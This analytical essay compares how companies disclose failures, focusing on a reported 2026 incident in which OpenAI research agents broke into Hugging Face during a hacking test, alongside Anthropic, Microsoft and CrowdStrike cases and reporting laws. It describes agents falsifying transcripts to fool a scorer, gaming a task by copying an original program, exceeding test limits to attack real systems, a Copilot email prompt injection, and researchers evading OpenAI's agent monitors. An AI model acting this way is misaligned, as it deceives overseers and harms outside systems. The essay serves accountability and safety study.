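At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, recorded something that had not happened. A transcript might show a different command from the one the computer had run, or a result the command had not produced. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

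OpenAI's own report appears to conflict with this finding. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but states that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators. If they use the same records, OpenAI's statement is wrong. Neither report shows which is the case, because the investigators had not seen OpenAI's text before publication and checking it was not part of their assignment.

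When AI agents are involved, an investigator first has to establish which records the agents could change. Earlier cases in which companies had logs did not raise this problem. CrowdStrike chose which crash dump to publish, but the faulty sensor could not forge one, just as an aircraft cannot alter the data on its flight recorder.

The most useful protection is a second record that the agents could not reach. Suppose a transcript shows an agent listing the files in a folder at 14:05, while a log at Hugging Face shows the same agent uploading a file at that moment. Either record might look normal by itself, and only someone with both could see that one was false. Hugging Face's logs were particularly valuable because OpenAI did not control them. For example, they helped establish when the attack ended. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show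 the same date.

Such comparisons depend on accurate times, but the transcripts did not have them for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half their estimates were within 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

The investigators also noted that OpenAI's copy of the message board may have been incomplete. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control over the system that stored the board, so the agents could have deleted messages first. The investigators think this unlikely, because the attempts at deletion they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to hide the messages.

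The investigators could not rule out that agents had falsified the transcripts more thoroughly without leaving a trace, since good falsification is hard to find. They argued against this because agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages between crude tests and perfect concealment, and they found no such stages. The agents also seemed to make no effort to disguise their reasoning, which often described the tampering openly. The investigation would have been much harder if the agents had learned to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, as future agents might.

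### What only OpenAI could describe

Everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was probably the company's best chance to prevent it, because the staff who responded traced the activity correctly to the hacking test and the message board. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders handling the outage in July did not know how significant the message board was, although another team at the company had seen an agent using it in May.

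OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June or why the team's observation in May failed to reach those leaders. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary post, published the same day, that they "should have". It admitted a fault only in the post. OpenAI had reason to consider the wording, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it earlier that week.

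In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was disappointed that the technical report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and gave none of the employees' reasoning. The lack of model quotes is less serious, because the summary post and the outside report both quote the models, but only OpenAI could supply the employees' reasoning.

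OpenAI disclosed some facts that reflect badly on its training methods. Before the incident, it had rewarded models for similar behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got into the original, copied it and received credit for a correct answer. Serious cases of agents sharing information without permission also rose sharply during one training run that contributed to the research model. The outside investigators could not have found this because their remit did not cover training.

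OpenAI's remedies include isolating tests more strictly, monitoring agents' reasoning much more widely, and training agents to stop when a task is impossible. The company also paused some training of its latest models. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is only moderately reassuring, because the company improved its monitors with hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

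People had also received an alert on 27 June, so faster alerts would not have been enough. OpenAI's more useful change is a rule that staff should pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, they would have had to stop the test on 27 June, because the activity they had found was real.

Outside advisers also helped OpenAI, including CrowdStrike, which validated key findings. OpenAI says it retained these experts to assist its lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep such work confidential. CrowdStrike's work is therefore less useful to readers than the METR and Redwood report, in which the outsiders wrote up their own findings.

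### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI called the work a "third-party assessment" when it announced it in July, and an "independent investigation" when it published its summary in August. Jackson and Ford call it the only independent postmortem of the break-in and credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers. But they object that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They also criticize the six days, the limited dates and the lack of access to the main model.

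The last objection, that the outside investigators had no access to the research model, is weaker than the others. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, the investigators could have rerun the test and seen how often the behaviour returned, but locking the model away was a sensible precaution.

METR defended the arrangement. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data during a busy time. Cotra also argued publicly that the world should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. Someone can consistently think OpenAI behaved better than most companies would have and still want a system that doesn't depend on its goodwill.

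By the definition used for the other cases, this was an invited investigation, not an independent review, because OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, selected the evidence and could redact the text. Outsiders had a limited part in an investigation that OpenAI ran, whereas under the NTSB's party system the agency runs the investigation and the manufacturer sends specialists to help.

The findings nevertheless look independent on the questions the investigators were allowed to answer. The investigators did several things that someone hired to reassure the public would have had little reason to do. They corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive, reported that the great majority of active agents had joined the attack, and found false records in OpenAI's data. They also tested whether the evidence they had been given was complete, and OpenAI responded to the poor result by giving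 them more evidence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's, which left most of the important questions unanswered and showed little reflection on decisions and safety culture. The difference is partly due to the terms of the outside investigation, under which the investigators could write frankly about the agents but OpenAI reserved the subject of its own decisions for itself.

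The outside investigators could have refused to take part unless OpenAI let them examine its management's decisions. A refusal would have put some pressure on the company, which had already promised a report and was facing public criticism. But if OpenAI had still said no, readers might never have learned how many agents were involved or that some of the transcripts were false. Accepting the restriction was reasonable for a first investigation of this kind, provided that nobody takes the lack of findings about OpenAI's management as approval.

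### Anthropic's judgement of its own models

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

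Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It could have blamed only the misconfiguration, and a company has little to gain from exaggerating a fault in its own models, so this part of the assessment is fairly credible.

Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. This conclusion favours the company and would benefit more from an outside check. A search for deception can easily fail. In the OpenAI investigation, the outsiders' first search missed the falsified records completely. Readers of OpenAI's report can compare it with an account by outsiders who had access to the transcripts, whereas both of Anthropic's conclusions are the company's judgements about its own models.

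The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a report on an incident that is not among these four, in which agents behaved in unsanctioned ways during cyber testing. Outside testers who find a problem themselves can publish what they saw without waiting for a company to invite them, and they presumably have their own logs of the test. Wijk and colleagues cite the report when they note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, a pattern that OpenAI's terms had prevented them from investigating.

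## What speed achieved and what the reports left out

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face break-in on the same day. In the other cases, an outside account came months after the company's or not at all. The table gives the number of days from the start of each failure to the company's first public statement, to its fullest report, and to any report by outsiders who had access to the company's staff or records.

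| Failure (counted from) | First statement | Fullest company report | Outside report | Cause the company named | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email intrusion (16 June 2023) | 25 | 82 | 291 | A crash dump containing the signing key | It had no evidence of such a dump |
| CrowdStrike outage (19 July 2024) | 0 | 18 | None | A pattern that used a 21st field when the sensor supplied 20 | Why every customer got the file at once |
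| Sycophantic GPT-4o (24 April 2025) | 5 or fewer | 8 | About 7 months | Several changes that together weakened the main reward signal | The value OpenAI placed on return visits |
| Grok's Nazi posts (7 July 2025) | 1 | 4 | None | An update that revived old instructions | Who approved the update |
| Claude faults (5 August 2025) | 24 | 43 | None | Three faults in the systems that run the models | How many bad answers users received |
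| Claude Code faults (4 March 2026) | 2 | 50 | None | A lower default setting, a bug and a length limit | What the lower default saved Anthropic |
| Hugging Face break-in (8 July 2026) | 13 | 49 | 49 | Agents cheating on a test, with weak isolation and monitoring | Why staff let the test continue on 27 June |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The table counts from the State Department's warning to Microsoft, although the hackers were already reading email in May 2023. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update eight days after the release began, or seven days after it ended. The Hugging Face figures start on 8 July, when Forlini says the core of the attack began. Counting from 11 July would make each of them three days shorter. The two-day figure for Claude Code refers to a post about the changed setting, which did not cover the other two faults.

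CrowdStrike, xAI and OpenAI (in 2025) were quickest to report because everyone could see their failures, while Anthropic and OpenAI (in 2026) first had to discover theirs.

A faster report could be more candid than a slower one. Within eight days, OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its own testers. CrowdStrike did not explain its release policy after 18 days, nor did Microsoft explain after 82 why a key from 2016 still worked. Lack of time may excuse a missing technical detail, but the people who made these decisions could have described them in the first week.

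### What people gained from the early accounts

Some people could act on the news, as security staff could with Microsoft's list of the intruders' internet addresses. In July 2026, a week after its first statement on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI named the third-party software its agents had exploited to reach the internet. It had already reported the flaw to the vendor. Anyone running that software needed to know in July and would have gained little by waiting for the 37-page report. OpenAI also said it was notifying the owners of other online services where its models had used exposed credentials.

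CrowdStrike's fullest report came too late to help with most repairs. It mainly helped customers decide whether to trust the next update.

Readers can also use early accounts to check rumours if the accounts contain evidence, such as CrowdStrike's crash dump or Anthropic's description of the 2025 faults. But OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in omitted the number of agents, and many people assumed there had been one or two. Five weeks later, the outside investigators counted about 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

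Another argument for speed is that evidence disappears and people forget. Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown how it lost its key, and X deleted some of the posts Grok had replied to. This is a good reason to collect evidence quickly, but it doesn't require quick publication. OpenAI copied its agents' message board on 20 July, and the outside investigators could still use the copy in August.

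Speed should matter most while customers are still using the faulty version. In several cases, though, the company had dealt with the immediate danger before it explained anything. CrowdStrike had withdrawn its file, xAI had switched its bot off, and OpenAI had nearly finished restoring the older GPT-4o. The clearest exception is the Claude faults of 2025, some of which were still degrading answers when Anthropic published its first notice. A developer who had known this could have switched models or checked code written by Claude more carefully. Nearly all the repairs were finished by the time Anthropic published its detailed postmortem.

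### How many models a company releases during an investigation

AI companies replace their products much faster than aircraft makers do, so a slow report may describe a model that few people still use. Anthropic's releases give a rough idea of the pace. It released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, the day the first of that summer's faults began. By 9 June 2026 it had released four more flagship models: Opus 4.5 in November, Opus 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 in April and Fable 5 in June. That is an average of one every 77 days, not counting smaller models and those with restricted access.

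| Investigation | Usual length | Flagship releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 postmortem | 43 days | Fewer than 1 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | 5–8 months | 2–3 |
| NTSB, major accident | 12–18 months | 5–7 |

If an NTSB-style board had opened an investigation in August 2025, Anthropic would have released about five newer flagship models before the earliest likely date for a final report. Technical advice about Opus 4.1 would have been little use by then. An airline can fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a report that takes 18 months can still protect passengers for a long time.

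Findings about a company's decisions stay useful for longer. Advice on how much weight to give tests with users, for example, would have applied to both OpenAI's April 2025 and August 2026 releases, even though the models were different. A board could also publish the facts early and its analysis later, as the NTSB does.

Even a fast board would have to choose its cases. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports an analysis of complaints on Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services. The analyst counted the days when a service received more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Four major AI apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The NTSB takes on close to 51 cases outside aviation in a whole year. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cloud Uptime Archive* that US agencies evaluate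 cars, but cloud services have no standard evaluation of reliability. Even with a new board, therefore, the company's account would remain the only one for most outages.

### Five kinds of omission

The gaps in the company reports fall into five groups. Some appear in nearly every report, while others depend on the company or on how much it chose to write.

| What was missing | How common | Fullest disclosure by a company |
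|---|---|---|
| Decisions and incentives | Nearly every report | OpenAI's 2025 admission that it overruled its testers |
| Corrections to earlier statements | Nearly every report | Microsoft's addendum, after the board's questions |
| Harm to users | Nearly every report, at least in part | Anthropic's 2025 figures for affected requests |
| Earlier warnings | Less common in long reports | OpenAI's 2026 timeline |
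| Data for recomputing a claim | Depends on the company | Anthropic's 2025 test code for the compiler fault |

The most important things the reports left out were the companies' decisions and incentives. When outsiders spoke to a company's staff or saw its documents, much of what they added concerned these, such as OpenAI's interest in return visits or Microsoft's pause in replacing its keys. Such facts help predict the next failure, because the same pressure can produce a different bug. They are also what a plaintiff's lawyer would most want, which probably helps explain why companies omit them.

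Companies also tend to replace earlier explanations without marking what changed. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". In August, it dated the alert to 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The July sentence may be accurate, since the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, but many readers would have taken it to mean that OpenAI had caught the break-in. The failure to mark such changes is hard to excuse, because a dated list of corrections at the top of a report would take almost no effort and reveal no trade secrets.

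The reports are usually more precise about how long a failure lasted than how much harm it did. In *Rethinking Reliability*, Courtney Nash (2022) examined about 7,000 software incidents and found no meaningful correlation between duration and severity. Severity was the company's own rating, so the result doesn't measure harm directly. Still, it is a good reason not to be reassured by a short duration, such as 78 minutes for CrowdStrike's file or four days for the GPT-4o update.

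Whether a company mentions earlier warnings depends partly on the length of its report. OpenAI's two long reports, from May 2025 and August 2026, described some, but its short post from April 2025 did not. The shortest public accounts are notices on status pages, where companies announce outages. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2025) gives no cause and has only two updates, one announcing an investigation and the other announcing that all services had recovered.

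A longer report is not always more informative. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, collected 3,087 public reports from three large cloud providers, covering various years from 2016 to 2024. Amazon's averaged 151 words, Google's 533 and Microsoft's 575. Microsoft's usually gave enough detail to extract a root cause, while Amazon's and Google's did not, even though Google's were nearly as long as Microsoft's. These are routine notices, and Amazon publishes separate, much longer reports on some major outages. The comparison suggests that how informative a report is depends more on the company's disclosure policy than on length.

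Policy also affects how much evidence a company includes. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's 2026 report was almost entirely text, with no code, while Hugging Face's shorter report on the same attack included code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face was the victim, so it had less reason to worry about how the evidence made it look. OpenAI may also have left out details that could help another attacker.

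### How often companies name a cause

Researchers have studied public incident reports on a larger scale, mostly for ordinary outages. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 32 popular internet services, including Gmail, Facebook and Netflix. For every month from 2009 to 2015, the researchers searched the web for outages of each service and read the first 30 results. They found 1,247 news stories and company postmortems about 597 unplanned outages, and at least four of them checked each outage's classification.

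They could find a cause for only 40% of the outages and a description of the repair for 24%, but they knew how long 69% had lasted. Customers can time an outage themselves, so a company gains little by hiding its length. Outsiders usually can't find the cause unless the company discloses it.

Among outages with a known cause, the most common causes were upgrades, network failures and software bugs, each involved in about 15% of cases. The researchers sorted causes into 13 categories, including storms, power cuts and human error, but none covers management decisions such as cutting back on testing or releasing to everyone at once. Companies may have rarely disclosed such decisions, or the researchers may not have been looking for them. Either way, the study can't show how often organisational causes contribute to outages.

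The figures probably understate how secretive companies were about failures in general, because the sample includes only outages that reached the news. They apply less well to the cases compared here, which were so prominent that the companies would have found it hard to stay silent. The data are also more than ten years old and cover outages, which are easier to recognise than flattery by a chatbot.

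For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (2025), Chu, Talluri and colleagues collected every incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted on their status pages up to August 2024. Of the 537 incidents, 33 (6%) had a postmortem. Anthropic had published postmortems for two of its 141 incidents, and OpenAI for 29 of its 365.

Most of these incidents were too small to need a long explanation, so 6% is less damning than it sounds. But OpenAI classed 46 of them as critical. Even if all 29 of its postmortems were about critical incidents, at least 17 critical incidents had none. When OpenAI did explain a ChatGPT or API failure, it published the explanation four to five days after the fix, on average. It could evidently investigate quickly, and it chose which failures to explain.

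The largest collection of public reports is the Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, which the software company Verica launched in 2021. At launch, it held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, and about a quarter identified a root cause, according to ITOps Times. That low share is unsurprising because the reports range from social media posts to full postmortems. By late 2022, the database had almost 10,000 reports.

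VOID's researchers would not want every report to name a root cause. Nash (2022) objected in the conference slides *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* that looking for one gives investigators an artificial place to stop and can lead to blame. The slides quote the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who calls a root cause "simply the place where you stop looking any further". Verica reported in 2022 that large companies were moving away from root cause analysis towards deeper analysis. Some companies may therefore have left out the term "root cause" because they had investigated more thoroughly, so the VOID figure can't be compared directly with the 40% in the outage study.

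Dekker's point applies to most of the reports here. CrowdStrike could truthfully have ended its explanation at the bad pattern file, the missing input, the tests that skipped field 21, or the decision to release to everyone at once. An engineer repairing the sensor needs to know about the missing input, but a customer deciding whether to renew a contract would learn more from the release decision.

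These collections also contain only the reports that companies chose to write. In *Gazing into the VOID*, Laura Nolan (2021), a reliability engineer formerly at Google, warned that public reports may be biased or incomplete, and noted that many of the most detailed ones come from smaller organisations. The largest companies, whose failures affect the most people, may therefore not be the best source of examples.

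### How managers explain bad results

In *Attributions in the Board Room*, Bettman and Weitz (1983) found a related habit in 181 annual letters to shareholders from 1972 and 1974. Managers blamed bad results on outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often than they credited such causes for good results. The researchers suggested that vanity was not the only explanation, because managers expect their plans to work and may honestly look for an unexpected obstacle when a plan fails.

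The companies here rarely blamed outsiders. X and Musk came closest when they pointed to the users who had prompted Grok. CrowdStrike, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that they were at fault, perhaps partly because a software company has few outside causes to blame. A manager can blame a poor year on the price of oil, but CrowdStrike had written both the pattern file and the sensor.

The preference for temporary causes applies better to software postmortems. A bug is temporary, and the company has usually fixed it before describing it. A habit of releasing updates to everyone at once, or of trusting user ratings over expert testers, lasts longer and worries customers more. A company can accept full responsibility for the bug and still avoid discussing the habit.

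Accepting responsibility can also make managers look capable. Salancik and Meindl (1984) studied 18 years of annual reports in *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control*. They found that managers of companies with unstable results were more willing to claim responsibility for bad outcomes as well as good ones, and argued that this made the managers look as if they were in control. A postmortem that explains a bug exactly and lists its repairs can have the same effect, and sometimes the company really is in control. An apology is therefore weak evidence of candour. Shareholder letters and engineering reports differ in many ways, so these studies suggest what to look for but can't show that any particular postmortem is misleading.

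### What a company's own investigators do better

It makes sense to let a company investigate itself first, because its engineers know the system and have the records. An outsider without Anthropic's code and chips, for example, would have had little chance of tracing one of the 2025 faults to a compiler. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), insiders used internal records to classify the causes of 156 serious incidents in the systems that run AI models. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, worked with incidents inside Microsoft and could compare failures of generative AI with those of the company's other services. Researchers who rely on public reports can't make that comparison, because they don't know about failures the company never announced.

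Companies that grant access usually keep some control over the result. The insiders who classified the 156 incidents thank their engineering managers for reviewing the paper. Such review is normal in industrial research and may have prevented mistakes, but it also gave the managers a chance to object to an unwelcome finding. That risk is small for a table of technical causes, but it would be larger for a paper about whether those managers had allowed enough time for testing.

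Supporters of self-investigation also argue that people speak more freely to colleagues than to officials. Telecom companies' worries about what might reach the Cyber Safety Review Board are some evidence for this. But an internal investigation doesn't guarantee openness. *Tales from the VOID*, a conference abstract (Nash, 2022), argued that root cause analysis can make people less willing to admit mistakes and to speak up about future dangers. Google's blameless rule is meant to prevent that. Even where the rule works, it helps the public only if the company publishes what its employees said, and editors may remove the frankest parts from a public report.

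Some companies have published such details. Nash's slides include excerpts from a 2019 report by GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. An engineer had noticed that one of its servers could not reconnect after a restart. The team found that a security certificate had expired and that the key needed to replace it was lost. Engineers had made the certificates for a trial and never meant to use them in the live service. GitLab explained that a year earlier the team had four engineers and three newcomers still learning the job.

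GitLab's account includes the staffing and the old shortcut that a report like CrowdStrike's leaves out, and it blames nobody by name. But GitLab was describing an outage it had prevented, so it had no angry customers and no lawsuit to fear. According to ITOps Times, fewer than 1% of the reports in VOID in 2021 examined a near miss like this one.

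## How outsiders can check a company's account afterwards

Outsiders checking a company's account of a failure need records from the time, access to people and systems that can explain them, and the freedom to choose the questions and publish the answers. If any one of these is missing, the check can fail. The Cyber Safety Review Board chose its own questions about Microsoft's stolen key, but the logs it might have used to answer the main one no longer existed. METR and Redwood had over a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI had ruled out questions about its own decisions. CrowdStrike's outside vendors may have seen everything they needed, but nobody published what they found.

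Records matter most, because nobody can recreate them later. In an example from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), security researchers showed that an email containing malicious instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Someone who saw only the leak might blame the model or the user. The text Copilot had just read would show that the email caused the leak, but outsiders rarely get such text. Existing systems for reporting AI incidents rely largely on public data, which doesn't include an agent's reasoning or browser history, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out.

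### Why AI failures are hard to repeat

An engineer with the right version of CrowdStrike's sensor and the faulty file could reproduce the crash on a test machine. An AI failure depends on more components, including the trained model, the system prompt, the settings, the tools and everything earlier in the conversation. If any of these has changed, failing to reproduce the problem proves little.

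Outsiders usually lose access to the model first. After OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, nobody outside the company could test it. Conversations with the model are also hard to get, because companies have good reasons not to publish them. The users who share their own mostly have a complaint, so their transcripts can show that a fault existed but not how common it was.

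Intermittent faults are also easy to miss by chance. If a fault spoils one answer in 500, someone who repeats the prompt 20 times has about a 4% chance of seeing a bad answer, and would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance. An engineer who gets 20 good answers from a customer's prompt therefore has almost no evidence that the fault is absent. Some faults also depend on conditions that customers can't recreate. A compiler error at Anthropic, for example, came and went with the number of requests a chip was handling.

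A company can avoid much of this by saving a copy of the model, its prompts and the surrounding code as soon as it discovers a failure. Storing these costs very little compared with training the model. OpenAI encrypted the research model that broke into Hugging Face. If it still has the encrypted copy, someone could test the model under safe conditions.

### Who decides what outsiders see

| Means | Who controls access | Usual speed | What reaches the public |
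|---|---|---|---|
| Invited investigation | The company | Weeks | A report, sometimes with redactions |
| Auditor or embedded evaluator | The company, through a contract | Continuous, with occasional reports | Whatever the contract allows |
| Regulator | The regulator, within its legal powers | Months to years | A decision, and sometimes the evidence |
| Lawsuit | The judge and the parties | Years | Court filings and trial evidence |
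| Whistleblower or journalist | Whoever is willing to talk | Days to many months | A story, often with anonymous sources |
| Test of a public product | Nobody | Hours to weeks | Everything the tester records |

Generally, only the slower ways of checking can force a company to answer. Delta's lawyers can demand CrowdStrike's internal messages, but more than a year into the case the public had seen very few of them. Within days of Grok 4's release, a programmer found it searching for Musk's opinions, but could only guess why.

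Invited outsiders can also test a company's safeguards. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes two researchers' three-week attempt to get past the system that OpenAI had been using in July to watch its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

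### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's arrangements with METR changed in the autumn of 2026. For a review published that October, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

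By then Anthropic had begun to host what it calls embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced METR's new role. Six METR staff have desks and company equipment at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

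METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of what METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR still published its conclusion, but readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust, much as they would a company's own.

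The main advantage of embedded evaluators is that they are already there when an incident happens. They can see records before anyone selects from them and talk to staff who still remember what happened. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists reporting incidents among the things such evaluators can do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is trying to become an embedded evaluator and so stands to benefit from the argument. The argument is still sound, because one of the two models involved was never meant for release.

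Anthropic's other large evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a further reason to want customers to trust the models. A reader would therefore have more confidence in a critical report from Accenture than in a favourable one, though its evaluators won't necessarily be lenient.

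Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which developers would state their safety claims, and evaluators would try to verify or falsify them and report publicly.

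Cotra's objection applies less to postmortems, because they contain many claims about past events. For example, OpenAI wrote that no tampering by its agents affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. An evaluator with access to those logs and the original records could probably settle that quickly. The reasons for a decision are harder to establish, but an evaluator can at least compare the published reason with what people wrote to one another at the time.

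### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". On 3 December the White House gave Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). It also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls.

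The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. Auditors also usually check on a schedule whether a company follows its stated rules, whereas accident investigators ask why one particular thing went wrong. A company might follow all its testing rules while another rule lets it send an update to every customer at once. The Accord would help the public more after a failure if the auditors' contracts required the company to give them its incident records and allowed them to publish.

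### What the law requires companies to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly require a company to notify an authority, not to explain what happened to the public. The rules below were in force in early December 2026, except for a New York law that had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | First report due | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No required explanation |
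| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same authorities | No required explanation |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | An annual report by that office |

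Since August 2025, the EU reporting duty has covered the most powerful general-purpose models, those the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code of practice, and OpenAI has signed all of it. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. The company must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep its documentation for at least five years.

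California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents", such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but reports are exempt from requests under the state's public-records law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a procedure for such incidents, from detection to external reporting.

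The state laws would not cover most of the failures in the earlier cases. A flattering chatbot or a month of careless coding is not a critical safety incident. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, because it injured nobody. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the agents' false transcripts met those conditions.

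The deadlines also depend on when a company realises that something has happened, so an incident it fails to recognise goes unreported. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after finding the evidence, faster than any of these rules would have required, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

An authority can still use a confidential notice to warn other companies, demand more information or spot a pattern across several firms. A company may also be more open in a document that customers and rivals won't read. But customers can't use the notice to decide whether to trust a product, and outside engineers can't test it against their own evidence.

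The published documents that SB 53 requires are more useful for outside checks. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards described in its framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and required the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had concluded, partly from "internal expert judgments", that the model lacked such autonomy. The watchdog could compare two public documents without anyone's permission, but it could not check the internal judgements that OpenAI's defence relied on.

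The state laws may not last in their present form. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, a December 2025 executive order created a process for identifying state AI policies that the federal government might challenge, and the Justice Department set up a task force for such challenges in January. The order does not itself suspend either law.

### OpenAI's deadlines for itself

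On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a voluntary procedure for publishing cases of misalignment, its term for models that act against human values and safety goals. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company then assigns it to one of three tracks. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the deadline is six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership.

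Even the slower deadline would be much shorter than the 43 and 50 days Anthropic took to produce its two reports. But the third track generally covers complex cases involving other organisations, which would include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI may publish an initial notice in such cases, but it has not set a comparable deadline for the full account, and security or legal duties can delay the details.

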